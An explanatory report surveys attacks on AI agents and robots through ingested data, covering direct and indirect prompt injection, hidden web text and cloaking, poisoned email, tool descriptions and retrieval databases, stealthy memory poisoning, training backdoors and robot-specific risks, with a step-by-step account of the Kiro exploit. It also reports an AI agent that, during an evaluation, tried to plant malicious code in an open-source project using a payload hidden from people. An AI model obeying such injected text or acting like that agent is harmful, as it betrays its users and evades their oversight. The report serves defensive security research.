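# Adversarial attacks through the data that AI agents and robots take in: entry points, extent and containment

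## What is the data ingestion layer, and why can data act as a command?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, or a related model that also takes in images, chooses actions toward a goal and other software carries them out. Some agents work on files, web pages and email accounts, and others control robots. All of them depend on a data ingestion layer, the parts that collect outside data and convert it into a form the model or controller can use. In a software agent, these parts include the web browser, file reader, mail connector and memory store. In a robot, they include the cameras, speech recogniser, laser scanner and the programs that receive messages from other machines.

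Outsiders can create or alter much of the data this layer collects. Anyone can publish a web page, send an email or tape a printed notice to a wall, and an attacker with the right equipment can falsify a sensor reading. An attack through ingested data uses such data to make the agent do something its owner did not ask for, often without breaking into any computer. Language models have made this easier because a model receives its instructions and the text it works on through the same channel.

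### One cycle of an agent

An agent works in a loop. It collects data, assembles the model's context (everything the model receives for one computation), plans, acts and stores the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow one request through it.

Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, its introductory text file. The program around the model gathers the user's message, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the machine. It arranges the messages in a list and gives each item a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server combines all of this into a single prompt, then converts the prompt into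 tokens, the numbered fragments of text that the model processes.

The model's output is either a final answer or a request to run a tool. Here the model requests a command that prints the README. The surrounding program runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the file's text is added to the end of the same stream as the user's request. One turn can contain hundreds of these tool calls before the model replies to the user.

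Simple agents use one model for all of this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes larger agents as having a separate planner and actor. The planner turns the goal and the observations into a sequence of actions, and the actor carries out the steps by calling tools.

Agents also take in text they stored earlier. Codex carries earlier messages and tool calls into each new turn, and when the token count passes a threshold, it replaces them with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. Some agents also keep a memory between conversations, so a sentence the agent read on Monday can be back in its context on Friday. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, an agent framework that people operate through instant-messaging apps.

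### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a version of this problem called SQL injection, after the database query language. If a website builds its queries by pasting in whatever visitors type, a visitor can type part of a query and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the query with marked gaps for the visitor's input, and the database engine never interprets what fills a gap as an instruction.

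In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A database engine handles the two by different mechanisms, but a language model processes its whole prompt in the same way, by predicting the next token.

The roles in the Codex prompt don't settle this, because the model receives a role as just another marker in the token stream. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use quite different markers for the same role. Each model learns what its own markers mean in training. How well does that learning hold up when a passage's wording suggests one role and its label another?

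Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role markers and writing style affect the role a model assigns to text. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using web text that was identical in every class except for the role markers around it, so that the classifiers could learn only the trace the markers leave. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". The same passages scored 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text, so their style outweighed the label. These figures come from one conversation in one model, but the pattern recurred in the other models they tested, where text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label still registered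 mostly as user text. In their tests on agents, attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. They treat the matter as a guessing problem: given the model's internal representation of a piece of text, decide whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

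P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. For single tokens some overlap is certain, since a word enters the model as the same vector whether a user or a web page supplied it. Deeper in the network, where representations also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. A good deal rests on that assumption, although the measurements by Ye and colleagues are a reason to accept it for the models they examined.

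The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not set a minimum rate at which attacks succeed in practice. Nor does it cover designs that take the decision away from the model, for instance by having a separate program authorise each tool call. David C reaches a similar position on practical grounds. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into misusing its authority, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. On that view, designers should put much of their effort into containment, which means limiting the effects of a successful attack.

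### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is any attack in which a model follows hostile text in its prompt as a command. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes into the user's input channel, for example by typing a message that overrides the developer's instructions or by adding a line to an otherwise harmless request.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that an agent will read during its task, so that the agent follows them as commands without the attacker ever interacting with it directly. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on systems that included Bing's GPT-4 chat. Most earlier work had assumed that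 the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a model retrieves outside text, processing that text resembles running a stranger's code. The attacker can put the text on a web page for a search to find, or send it by email.

An attacker who injects instructions indirectly can use whatever access the victim has given the agent, which may include a mailbox, a file system or a robot arm, whereas one who injects them directly has only the access that the input channel already gives. A single planted page can also reach every agent that retrieves it.

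Hostile data can also do harm without containing any instruction. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate route, giving the example of an attacker who supplies the value for a sensitive financial parameter. A filter that looks for commands will not detect a false account number. This report uses "context poisoning" to mean corrupting the description of the world that a model receives. Data poisoning means planting false or hostile material in stored data that a system will use later, such as a training set, a retrieval database or a memory.

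### The robot autonomy stack

Robots run the same loop through a longer chain of software, the robot autonomy stack. Sensors produce raw signals, including images, sound, laser distances and joint angles. Perception software turns these signals into structured observations, such as "cup, left edge of table". State estimation combines observations over time into a running estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. Planning software uses the task and this estimate to produce a series of steps. Control software converts each step into motion that the joints can follow, and the motors carry it out. The sensors then record how the world has changed, and the loop starts again.

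*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots built on large pretrained models, adds two parts that are easy to overlook because they make no decisions. The first is middleware, which carries messages between the other parts. The best-known example is ROS 2, in which programs exchange messages on named topics. The second is external infrastructure, which covers the cloud services, memory stores and remote tools that the robot relies on.

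*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a language model sits above classical control. When a person says "clean the kitchen", the model breaks the goal into executable steps. A translation module converts the steps into function calls or short scripts, which the hardware executes. The model then receives the observed outcome and can revise the plan. SayCan was an early system of this type. The plan exists as readable text or code before the robot moves, so another program can inspect it.

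The other arrangement is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide a VLA into a visual encoder, which turns the image into vectors, a language model, which combines those vectors with the instruction, and an action decoder, which outputs movement commands. They treat RT-2 as the turning point because its designers represented robot actions as tokens, so a language model could generate movement much as it generates words. Many VLAs output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from one observation. A VLA may never produce a readable plan, so a separate checker can inspect only the input images and the output movements. A VLA also inherits its language model's susceptibility to prompt injection.

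### The first boundary an attack compromises

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a source the operator does not control into a part of the system that relies on it. The README's contents cross one when they enter the Codex prompt, and a camera image crosses one when it enters the perception system. Connecting more tools creates more boundaries. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

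An attack on a robot usually crosses several boundaries before anything moves, which makes attacks hard to compare. "Prompt injection" could mean a typed command, a poisoned document or a poster. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, therefore classify each attack by the first trust boundary that the attacker directly compromises. They write an attack as a tuple,

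A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

in which B₀ is that first boundary, M the mechanism, P the path along which the corruption spreads and E the final effect.

An attacker might tape a notice to a warehouse wall telling robots to leave their loads by the back door. The camera works properly and the robot reads the words correctly. Here B₀ is the physical scene, M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan and then the movement commands, and E is a pallet in the wrong place. If the attacker instead shines a light into the lens so that the robot fails to see a shelf, the effect might again be a misplaced pallet, but B₀ is now the sensor. Protecting the robot from the light requires perception that withstands interference. Better vision would not protect it from the notice, which it already reads correctly, so it needs a rule about who may give it orders.

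The same rule applies to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers, for example with a particular object in view. The first compromised boundary is the training supply chain, whatever the trigger looks like. Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve kinds of entry point and acknowledge that assigning an attack to one of them sometimes takes judgment, especially for VLAs, where perception, reasoning and action are closely coupled.

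### Measuring success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. For robots, Liu and colleagues split this rate in two. The planning-layer rate is the share of tasks in which the plan satisfies the attacker's goal, and the execution-layer rate is the share in which the final state of the world satisfies it. If 60 of 100 plans satisfied the attacker's goal but only 15 produced the intended outcome, the rates would be 60% and 15%. The rates can differ because the arm cannot reach far enough, a collision limit stops the movement or the robot lacks the necessary skill. An ASR based only on the model's text will therefore tend to overstate the physical risk.

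An ASR also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A fixed attack uses the same inputs whatever happens, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour or defences. A low ASR against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks and human testers reached ASRs close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

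### When the output is motion

A software agent can do lasting damage, but a deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, while a robot's collision cannot be undone. Physical harm also depends on circumstances, which is mostly not true of harmful text. Huang and colleagues give the example of the command "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A safety check on a robot therefore needs information about the robot's surroundings, which comes through the same ingestion layer that the attacker may have corrupted.

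Errors also build up. A slightly wrong image produces a slightly wrong movement, the movement changes the camera's view, and the robot bases its next decision on that view. At 20 control steps a second, a one-millimetre error in the same direction at each step adds up to 20 centimetres in ten seconds. A check that examines each step separately could pass all of them.

A VLA also has limited time to compute its actions. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) studied π0.5, a VLA that issues a command every 50 milliseconds but needs 221 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to compute one chunk of actions. During the computation, a robot can stand still, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, or keep moving on older actions, which are based on an out-of-date picture. Liu and Thapa Magar simulated the second option in 4,000 episodes and counted a safety violation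 whenever the arm shifted an uninvolved object by more than 2 centimetres or pressed with more than 150 newtons on something it should not.

| Camera position | Violations, no delay | Violations, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points with the familiar view and 37 with the rotated one. The results come from one model in simulation, with no attacker. They still matter for defence, because any check that must finish before the robot moves adds delay. If the pattern carries over to deliberate interference, that delay will do the most harm when the robot's picture of its surroundings is already wrong.

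## How do attacks reach a software agent through the content it reads during a task?

*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviews a series of disclosures by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and finds that every attack began with untrusted content reaching a model. Willison considers an agent most dangerous when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

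### Web pages

Shops, job sites and mail services let strangers add text to pages that people already trust, so an attacker often doesn't need to publish a page. For this reason, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ran its tests on copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, where outsiders can write reviews, comments, posts and profile texts.

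The agent may receive a page in quite a different form from the one a person sees. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical page-reading tool. It strips the tags from the HTML (the page's source code), numbers each button, link and block of text, and passes the list to the model. Other agents work from the full HTML or from screenshots. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for planting traps in security exercises, lists visible text, hidden nodes, comments, metadata and accessibility attributes (labels meant for screen readers) as parts of a page's structure that can carry a trap. A person using an ordinary browser sees only the visible text.

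*AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes ways to exploit the difference between what a person sees and what a model reads. An attacker can hide text by matching its colour to the background or positioning it outside the window. A malicious font file can display different letters from those in the code, so that the person and the model read different sentences. Instructions can also be hidden in the pixel values of an image. The paper cites a test on 280 static pages in which instructions placed in HTML elements altered the model's summary in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Some page readers remove invisible content before passing the page to the model, but this does not stop attacks in visible text, such as a hostile product review.

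A server can also send agents a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. Franklin and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zychlinski (2025) in which a script checks the visitor's browser attributes, network address and behaviour for signs of automation. If the visitor appears to be an agent, the server sends a page that looks identical but contains injected instructions. A person who later opens the same link to investigate will see the harmless version. Requiring agents to identify themselves to websites would make this attack easier, because the script would no longer have to infer which visitors are agents.

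An agent in a browser can have access to every site the user has signed in to. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an agent weakens this separation because each tool that fetches pages, reads files or sends requests moves data between zones the browser would otherwise keep apart. Text on one site can therefore lead to an action on another.

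The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated such an attack at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. According to Heath Callahan of Forkast, hidden instructions in a web page took over Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge without a click, and some vendors declined to patch. In *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zahn (2026) describes the entry point as a single email and adds that the attack defeated Claude's ask-before-acting mode. OpenAI was due to shut down Atlas four days after the demonstration.

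### Email, calendars and documents

Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to its inbox. The message's text enters an agent's context through a connector, a component that lets the agent fetch items from the user's account. If the agent goes through the inbox on its own, this can happen without the recipient opening the message.

ShadowLeak, which the security firm Radware found in 2025, worked this way against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the attacker's email hid commands in white-on-white text or microscopic type. When the agent worked through the victim's Gmail, it followed these commands and sent personal data to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so security tools on the victim's computer or company network could not detect the theft. According to heise online's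 *ShadowLeak*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it about six weeks later and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

The researchers told The Record that the technique would also work through Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint, since any connector that brings text into the agent creates an opening. Other demonstrations from the same summer support this claim. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) describes how a single document exposed data in a connected Google Drive. OpenAI has since mitigated that route. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT's Gmail connector and leak emails* covers an attack that began with a calendar invitation. The article recommends changing a Google setting so that only invitations from known senders appear automatically. This reduces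 the number of people who can write to the calendar, but the model remains just as likely to follow instructions it reads there.

The attacker is sometimes a document's legitimate author. Franklin and colleagues cite Keuper (2025) on scientific peer review, where authors hid white or tiny text in their manuscripts. The text survived conversion to PDF and then to the plain format the reviewing model received, and it significantly increased how often the model recommended acceptance.

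### Code repositories and tool results

Anyone with an account on a public code-hosting site such as GitHub can usually open an issue, comment on one or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A coding agent retrieves these with a tool, and the text enters its context as the tool's result. Because the agent typically runs on a developer's machine with terminal access, a successful attack can run commands there. It can also get hostile code merged into software that other people install. Kim and colleagues count malicious software packages as hostile data too, because the package itself is harmful.

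The attacker may be another agent. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) recounts a disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a routine evaluation, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a publicly used open-source project on the live internet. After inferring that an AI assistant helped run the project, the agent wrote a payload that the assistant could read but people could not see.

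Tool results also include search results and replies from online services. A tool that hasn't been compromised can still return hostile text, because a search engine, for example, returns pages written by other people. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists two flaws in Cursor, an AI code editor, that attackers could exploit through poisoned search results or a connected tool server, with no click from the user. The injected text led to the overwriting of a program that Cursor's sandbox relied on. Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

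### Tool descriptions from outside servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools that outside servers provide. Each server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, and the agent's software adds these to the model's context so that the model can choose which tool to use. Whoever runs the server can therefore put text into the model's context before it calls any tool.

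In tool-description poisoning, the server's operator hides instructions in a tool's description. The operator might, for example, tell the model to include private data whenever it calls a certain tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that the agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. Kim and colleagues separate hostile descriptions from hostile code in the tool. This distinction matters when reviewing a server, because the code can be harmless while the description redirects the agent. A poisoned description can also make the agent misuse other tools, since the model reads all the descriptions together.

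Getting a user to connect a malicious server is harder than publishing a web page, although a misleading installation screen can make it easier. Adversa AI describes a Cursor flaw in which a crafted link opened the installation dialog with so much blank space in the command that the harmful part was out of view. There is less evidence of damage from poisoned descriptions than from email or web pages. Chu lists the malicious server among three "production incidents", but the passage describes what such a server could do and gives no date or victim.

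### From a web page to a running program

A flaw in Kiro, Amazon Web Services' AI code editor, shows how a page can lead to code running on the reader's computer. Fishbein (2026) published an account of it, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, for the security firm Intezer in July, after joint work with Eran Segal of Kodem Security.

Kiro keeps a configuration file that lists the user's MCP servers and the exact command that starts each one. Anyone who can edit this file can choose a program for the computer to run. Kiro's agent could write to the file without approval, and Kiro reloaded it after every change. The researchers tested the attack on their own machines:

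1. They set up a page that looked like ordinary programming documentation. It also contained a block of instructions in white, one-pixel text.
2. The user asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Kiro requested permission to open an unfamiliar address, and the user agreed.
3. Kiro downloaded the HTML and gave it to the model, hidden block included. The block presented itself as a set-up task and asked for a new server entry in the configuration file.
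4. The model wrote the entry with its file-writing tool. Kiro mentioned that it had written a file but did not show the contents or ask for approval.
5. Kiro reloaded the configuration and ran the command in the new entry, which was the attacker's code. A warning sometimes appeared, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered.
6. Every ten seconds the code sent the computer's name, the username and the operating system to the researchers' server. It could equally have run any other command available to the user.

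The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. When it failed, the model had either summarised the page and ignored the hidden text or followed only part of that text. The user's request probably helped because it told Kiro to follow the page's instructions, although the user had approved only the download of the page. Fishbein argues that a request to summarise some documentation would be enough, but the demonstration doesn't use one.

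The researchers reported the flaw on 11 February 2026. AWS said on 3 April that the latest release fixed it, and the researchers confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* (2025), by Rehberger, had already described two similar attacks on Kiro, one through the same configuration file and one through a settings file that lists which commands may run without approval. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin from June, covers a third variant, in which the agent could write to files that run automatically when the user opens a folder. Adversa AI's list treats this bulletin as the record of the Intezer finding, but the bulletin credits Cymulate, not Intezer, and Fishbein wrote that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a flaw, for Intezer's report. The repeated flaws suggest that a general rule about where an agent may write would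 work better than protecting sensitive files one at a time.

### Forging the user's own actions

Two other attacks from July 2026 reached the agent by imitating its user. The first targeted Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The Hacker News (2026) reported Manifold Security's findings and independently checked the extension's code. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. A click on a particular page element started a task, but the extension never checked whether the click came from a person or a script.

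Another extension could therefore start one of the nine tasks, provided it could run scripts on claude.ai. Constantin (2026) omitted this condition in *AI agent security*, writing that any installed extension could do so. In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 9.6 in that mode, compared with 7.7 in the default mode. Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem. The flaw remained unpatched as of 14 July. By September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) had reported that a single extension could hijack AI features in five products built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome.

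Zenity Labs found the second attack, AgentForger, in which one altered ChatGPT link could create a new agent under an employee's account, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The agent inherited the employee's app permissions, skipped the usual approval steps and checked the attacker's inbox for instructions every five minutes. OpenAI removed the part of the address that made this possible and detected no abuse, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. Training a model to ignore commands in email would have done little to stop this attack, because the attacker had set up the agent to obey them.

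### False data without a command

The hidden text in the Kiro attack asked for something to be done. Choi and colleagues studied attacks in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but acts on forged data. They call this agent data injection. In their notation, I is the instruction, D_T is trusted data such as the sender field of an email, D_U is untrusted data such as its body, and D_A is the text that the attacker adds to the body. When an injected instruction succeeds, the model behaves roughly as if it had received

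LLM(I + D_A, D_T, D_U)

so the attacker's text has joined the instruction. When agent data injection succeeds, it behaves as if it had received

LLM(I, D_T + D_A, D_U)

and the text has joined the trusted data.

The technique relies on the punctuation that separates fields. Conventional software interprets this punctuation by exact rules, so a tool can neutralise a quotation mark in an email by placing a backslash before it. A language model does not apply these rules exactly and may still treat the mark as the end of a field. It can then mistake the text that follows for a second email from a different sender.

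Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions of the attack on real products. The first targeted Claude in Chrome and two other web agents. A product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that tried to read more while summarising the reviews bought the product. The second targeted the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A GitHub comment contained text that looked like a separate comment from the project's maintainer, with a command to run. In the third, the description of a pull request included a forged record of a code review tool returning harmless code. The agents treated the review as done and merged the real code, which was malicious.

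User approval offered little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say which element it would click, and the coding agents justified their commands with the same forged evidence that had misled them. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the button attack because it gave page elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict. Across six models without added defences, the forged punctuation worked in 31.3 to 43.3% of attempts on JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3 to 100% of those on web page data. Against leading defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, and forged data in up to 50%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

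Choi and colleagues classify their attack as indirect prompt injection. The fake button is context poisoning under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction. The forged maintainer's comment falls between the two, because it contains a command but works only if the user has asked for the maintainer's advice.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can steer an agent with biased, misleading or false information alone, without forging anything. The paper proposes that agents check claims against other evidence and assess the reliability of each source, as automated fact-checking systems do. Such information is harder to defend against than forged metadata, because random identifiers can protect a button and provenance records can show who wrote a comment, but neither can establish whether a correctly attributed claim is true.

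Even accurate information can mislead through its framing. Franklin and colleagues describe a page that repeatedly calls a product "the industry-standard solution", which makes a model more likely to repeat that judgement in a summary. They also cite an experiment in which shopping agents read distressing stories and then chose less nutritious groceries on the same budget. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can shift an agent's choices, but not that an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen product. A filter would struggle to distinguish an attack that relies on framing from ordinary advertising.

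### The six classes of agent trap

Franklin and colleagues define an "agent trap" as any content designed to mislead or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps by the part of the agent's operation that each one targets.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hidden page text, image data or formatting code carries commands |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording shifts the agent's conclusions, or a harmful request poses as a security exercise |
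| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False material enters a retrieval database, a memory store or the examples a model learns from |
| Behavioural control | Action | Embedded commands override safeguards, send out private data or start a sub-agent under the attacker's instructions |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | One signal, such as a fabricated financial report, sets off a chain of reactions |
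| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | The agent's output tires or misleads the person who approves its actions |

The classes overlap. The page in the Kiro attack used content injection to avoid the user's notice and behavioural control to change the configuration file. Sorting attacks by target helps decide which component needs protection, but it is less useful for identifying who can launch one, because the same hidden instruction could arrive by web page, email or pull request.

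The evidence is also uneven. *AI Agent Traps* describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than the others. Franklin made a stronger claim in an X post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*: "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks." The two statements are compatible if a single demonstration of each type is enough. For the human-in-the-loop class, the paper's main example is an incident report in which hidden text caused AI summarisers to present ransomware commands as repair steps. The forged maintainer's comment is a stronger example because the coding agents showed the user a plausible but false reason to approve the attacker's command.

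## How can stored data carry an attack into later tasks?

The hidden text in the Kiro attack had to work while the agent was reading the page. If an attacker gets similar text into a store that the agent consults later, the text can take effect weeks afterwards, when nobody remembers the page or email that carried it. Such stores include retrieval databases, which a system searches when a question comes in, and an agent's long-term memory, which holds notes it writes for later use. Training data is the hardest to clean up, because deleting a poisoned file after training does not remove its effect on the model.

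### Retrieval databases

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. An encoder f turns the question Q and each stored passage T into vectors, and the retriever scores each passage by how similar the two vectors are:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

The model receives the k passages with the highest scores. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The passage must score among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context (the generation condition).

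Suppose a shop's AI assistant retrieves three passages for the question "How long do I have to return a jacket?" The true limit is 30 days, and an attacker wants the assistant to say 5. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Score | Reaches the model? | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: repeats the question and says nothing else | 0.95 | Yes | No answer |
| Planted: repeats the question, then states a 5-day limit | 0.83 | Yes | 5 days |
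| Genuine returns policy | 0.78 | Yes | 30 days |
| Genuine page on delivery times | 0.66 | No | No answer |
| Planted: a convincing notice about "the new 5-day rule" | 0.61 | No | 5 days |

Only the passage that scores 0.83 meets both conditions. Even then the model sees the genuine policy beside it and may prefer that.

Zou and colleagues built each passage from two pieces of text, one to raise the similarity score and one to carry the false answer. Without access to the retriever or the model, they planted five passages per target question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions in one standard dataset.

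Planted text competes only for the k places, so five planted passages among millions can fill every place in a system that retrieves five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Similarly, *ImportSnare* (2025) used poisoned programming manuals to steer a coding model towards a hostile software package, and the attack began to succeed more often once poisoned documents exceeded 3% of those mentioning the genuine package, or only 0.01% of the database. A larger database still gives some protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), attack success declined overall as the database grew and more genuine passages competed for the same places.

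Many working systems also split documents into chunks and use a second model, a reranker, to reorder the retrieved chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity score its best chunk kept. At a chunk size of 128, the median for the PoisonedRAG attack was 32%, and every document fell below the 70% that a chunk needed to get past the reranker reliably. They then designed an attack in which each chunk contains the whole false argument, and its median was 81%. Chunking therefore protects mainly against attackers who haven't planned for it. It should also protect less against very short planted texts, which can fit into one chunk.

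How often the planted passage misleads the model varies a good deal. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested a single planted document that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for another. In tests on eight models, this attack was the most effective one against Mistral-7B, but older attacks worked better against some of the others. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models and recorded success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. With so few scenarios the percentages are rough, but they differ enough that the 97% from 2024 is a poor guide to any particular system today.

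### Long-term memory

A poisoned memory entry can affect every session, while a poisoned passage affects only the questions for which it is retrieved. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its long-term notes and standing instructions in text files, loads the core files at the start of each task and can edit them as it works.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, describe how an email exploits this. In slightly simplified form, the agent A first processes the email x:

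(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x)

Here s is the stored memory, t the current task, y the reply the user sees and Δs the change to memory. In a later session the user makes a new request q, and no email is present:

b = A(s + Δs, q, ∅)

An email can affect an agent's behaviour in later tasks if the agent saves what it says. Suppose an attacker's email says that the user's landlord has changed banks and gives a new account number, which the agent saves while summarising the inbox. When the user asks it to pay the rent two weeks later, the agent uses the attacker's account number as something it already knows. A filter on incoming data would find nothing in that second session, because the number is already in the agent's memory.

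Some attackers can insert false memories into an agent by sending it queries, without planting a document. Chu reports that MINJA, a 2025 attack, did this with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often false entries were stored, not how often the attack was completed. Chu also found no benchmark up to April 2026 that tested attacks across sessions.

Zhang and colleagues published a set of 108 test cases in July 2026. Each case contains a false memory for the agent to adopt, an inbox with one hostile email, and a request in a later session. An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the memory, doesn't reveal this in its reply, and later acts differently because of the memory.

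Their attack, MemGhost, uses a language model that they trained to write the hostile email. During training, they tried out drafts on a local imitation of a personal agent and scored how well each draft got the memory stored without the visible reply revealing it. The attacker then sends one email and gets no feedback from the victim's agent. These are the results on 56 cases held back from training, with the user asking the agent to check the inbox:

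| Model | Memory stored | Kept from user | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax tended to print its reasoning in its replies, which exposed the attack. When a scheduler started the inbox check with no user present, the attack's overall success rate rose to 87.5% for GPT-5.4, 71.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 78.6% for MiniMax. Five simpler attacks written by hand never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

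Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept those in which the false memory, when they inserted it directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. This selection makes the attack look somewhat more effective, because an arbitrary false memory would change the agent's behaviour less often.

### Training data

In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor at every model size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. Because that number is fixed, the attack doesn't become harder as datasets grow, as it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data. In a set of a million documents, 250 is one in 4,000, and in a set of a billion it is one in 4 million.

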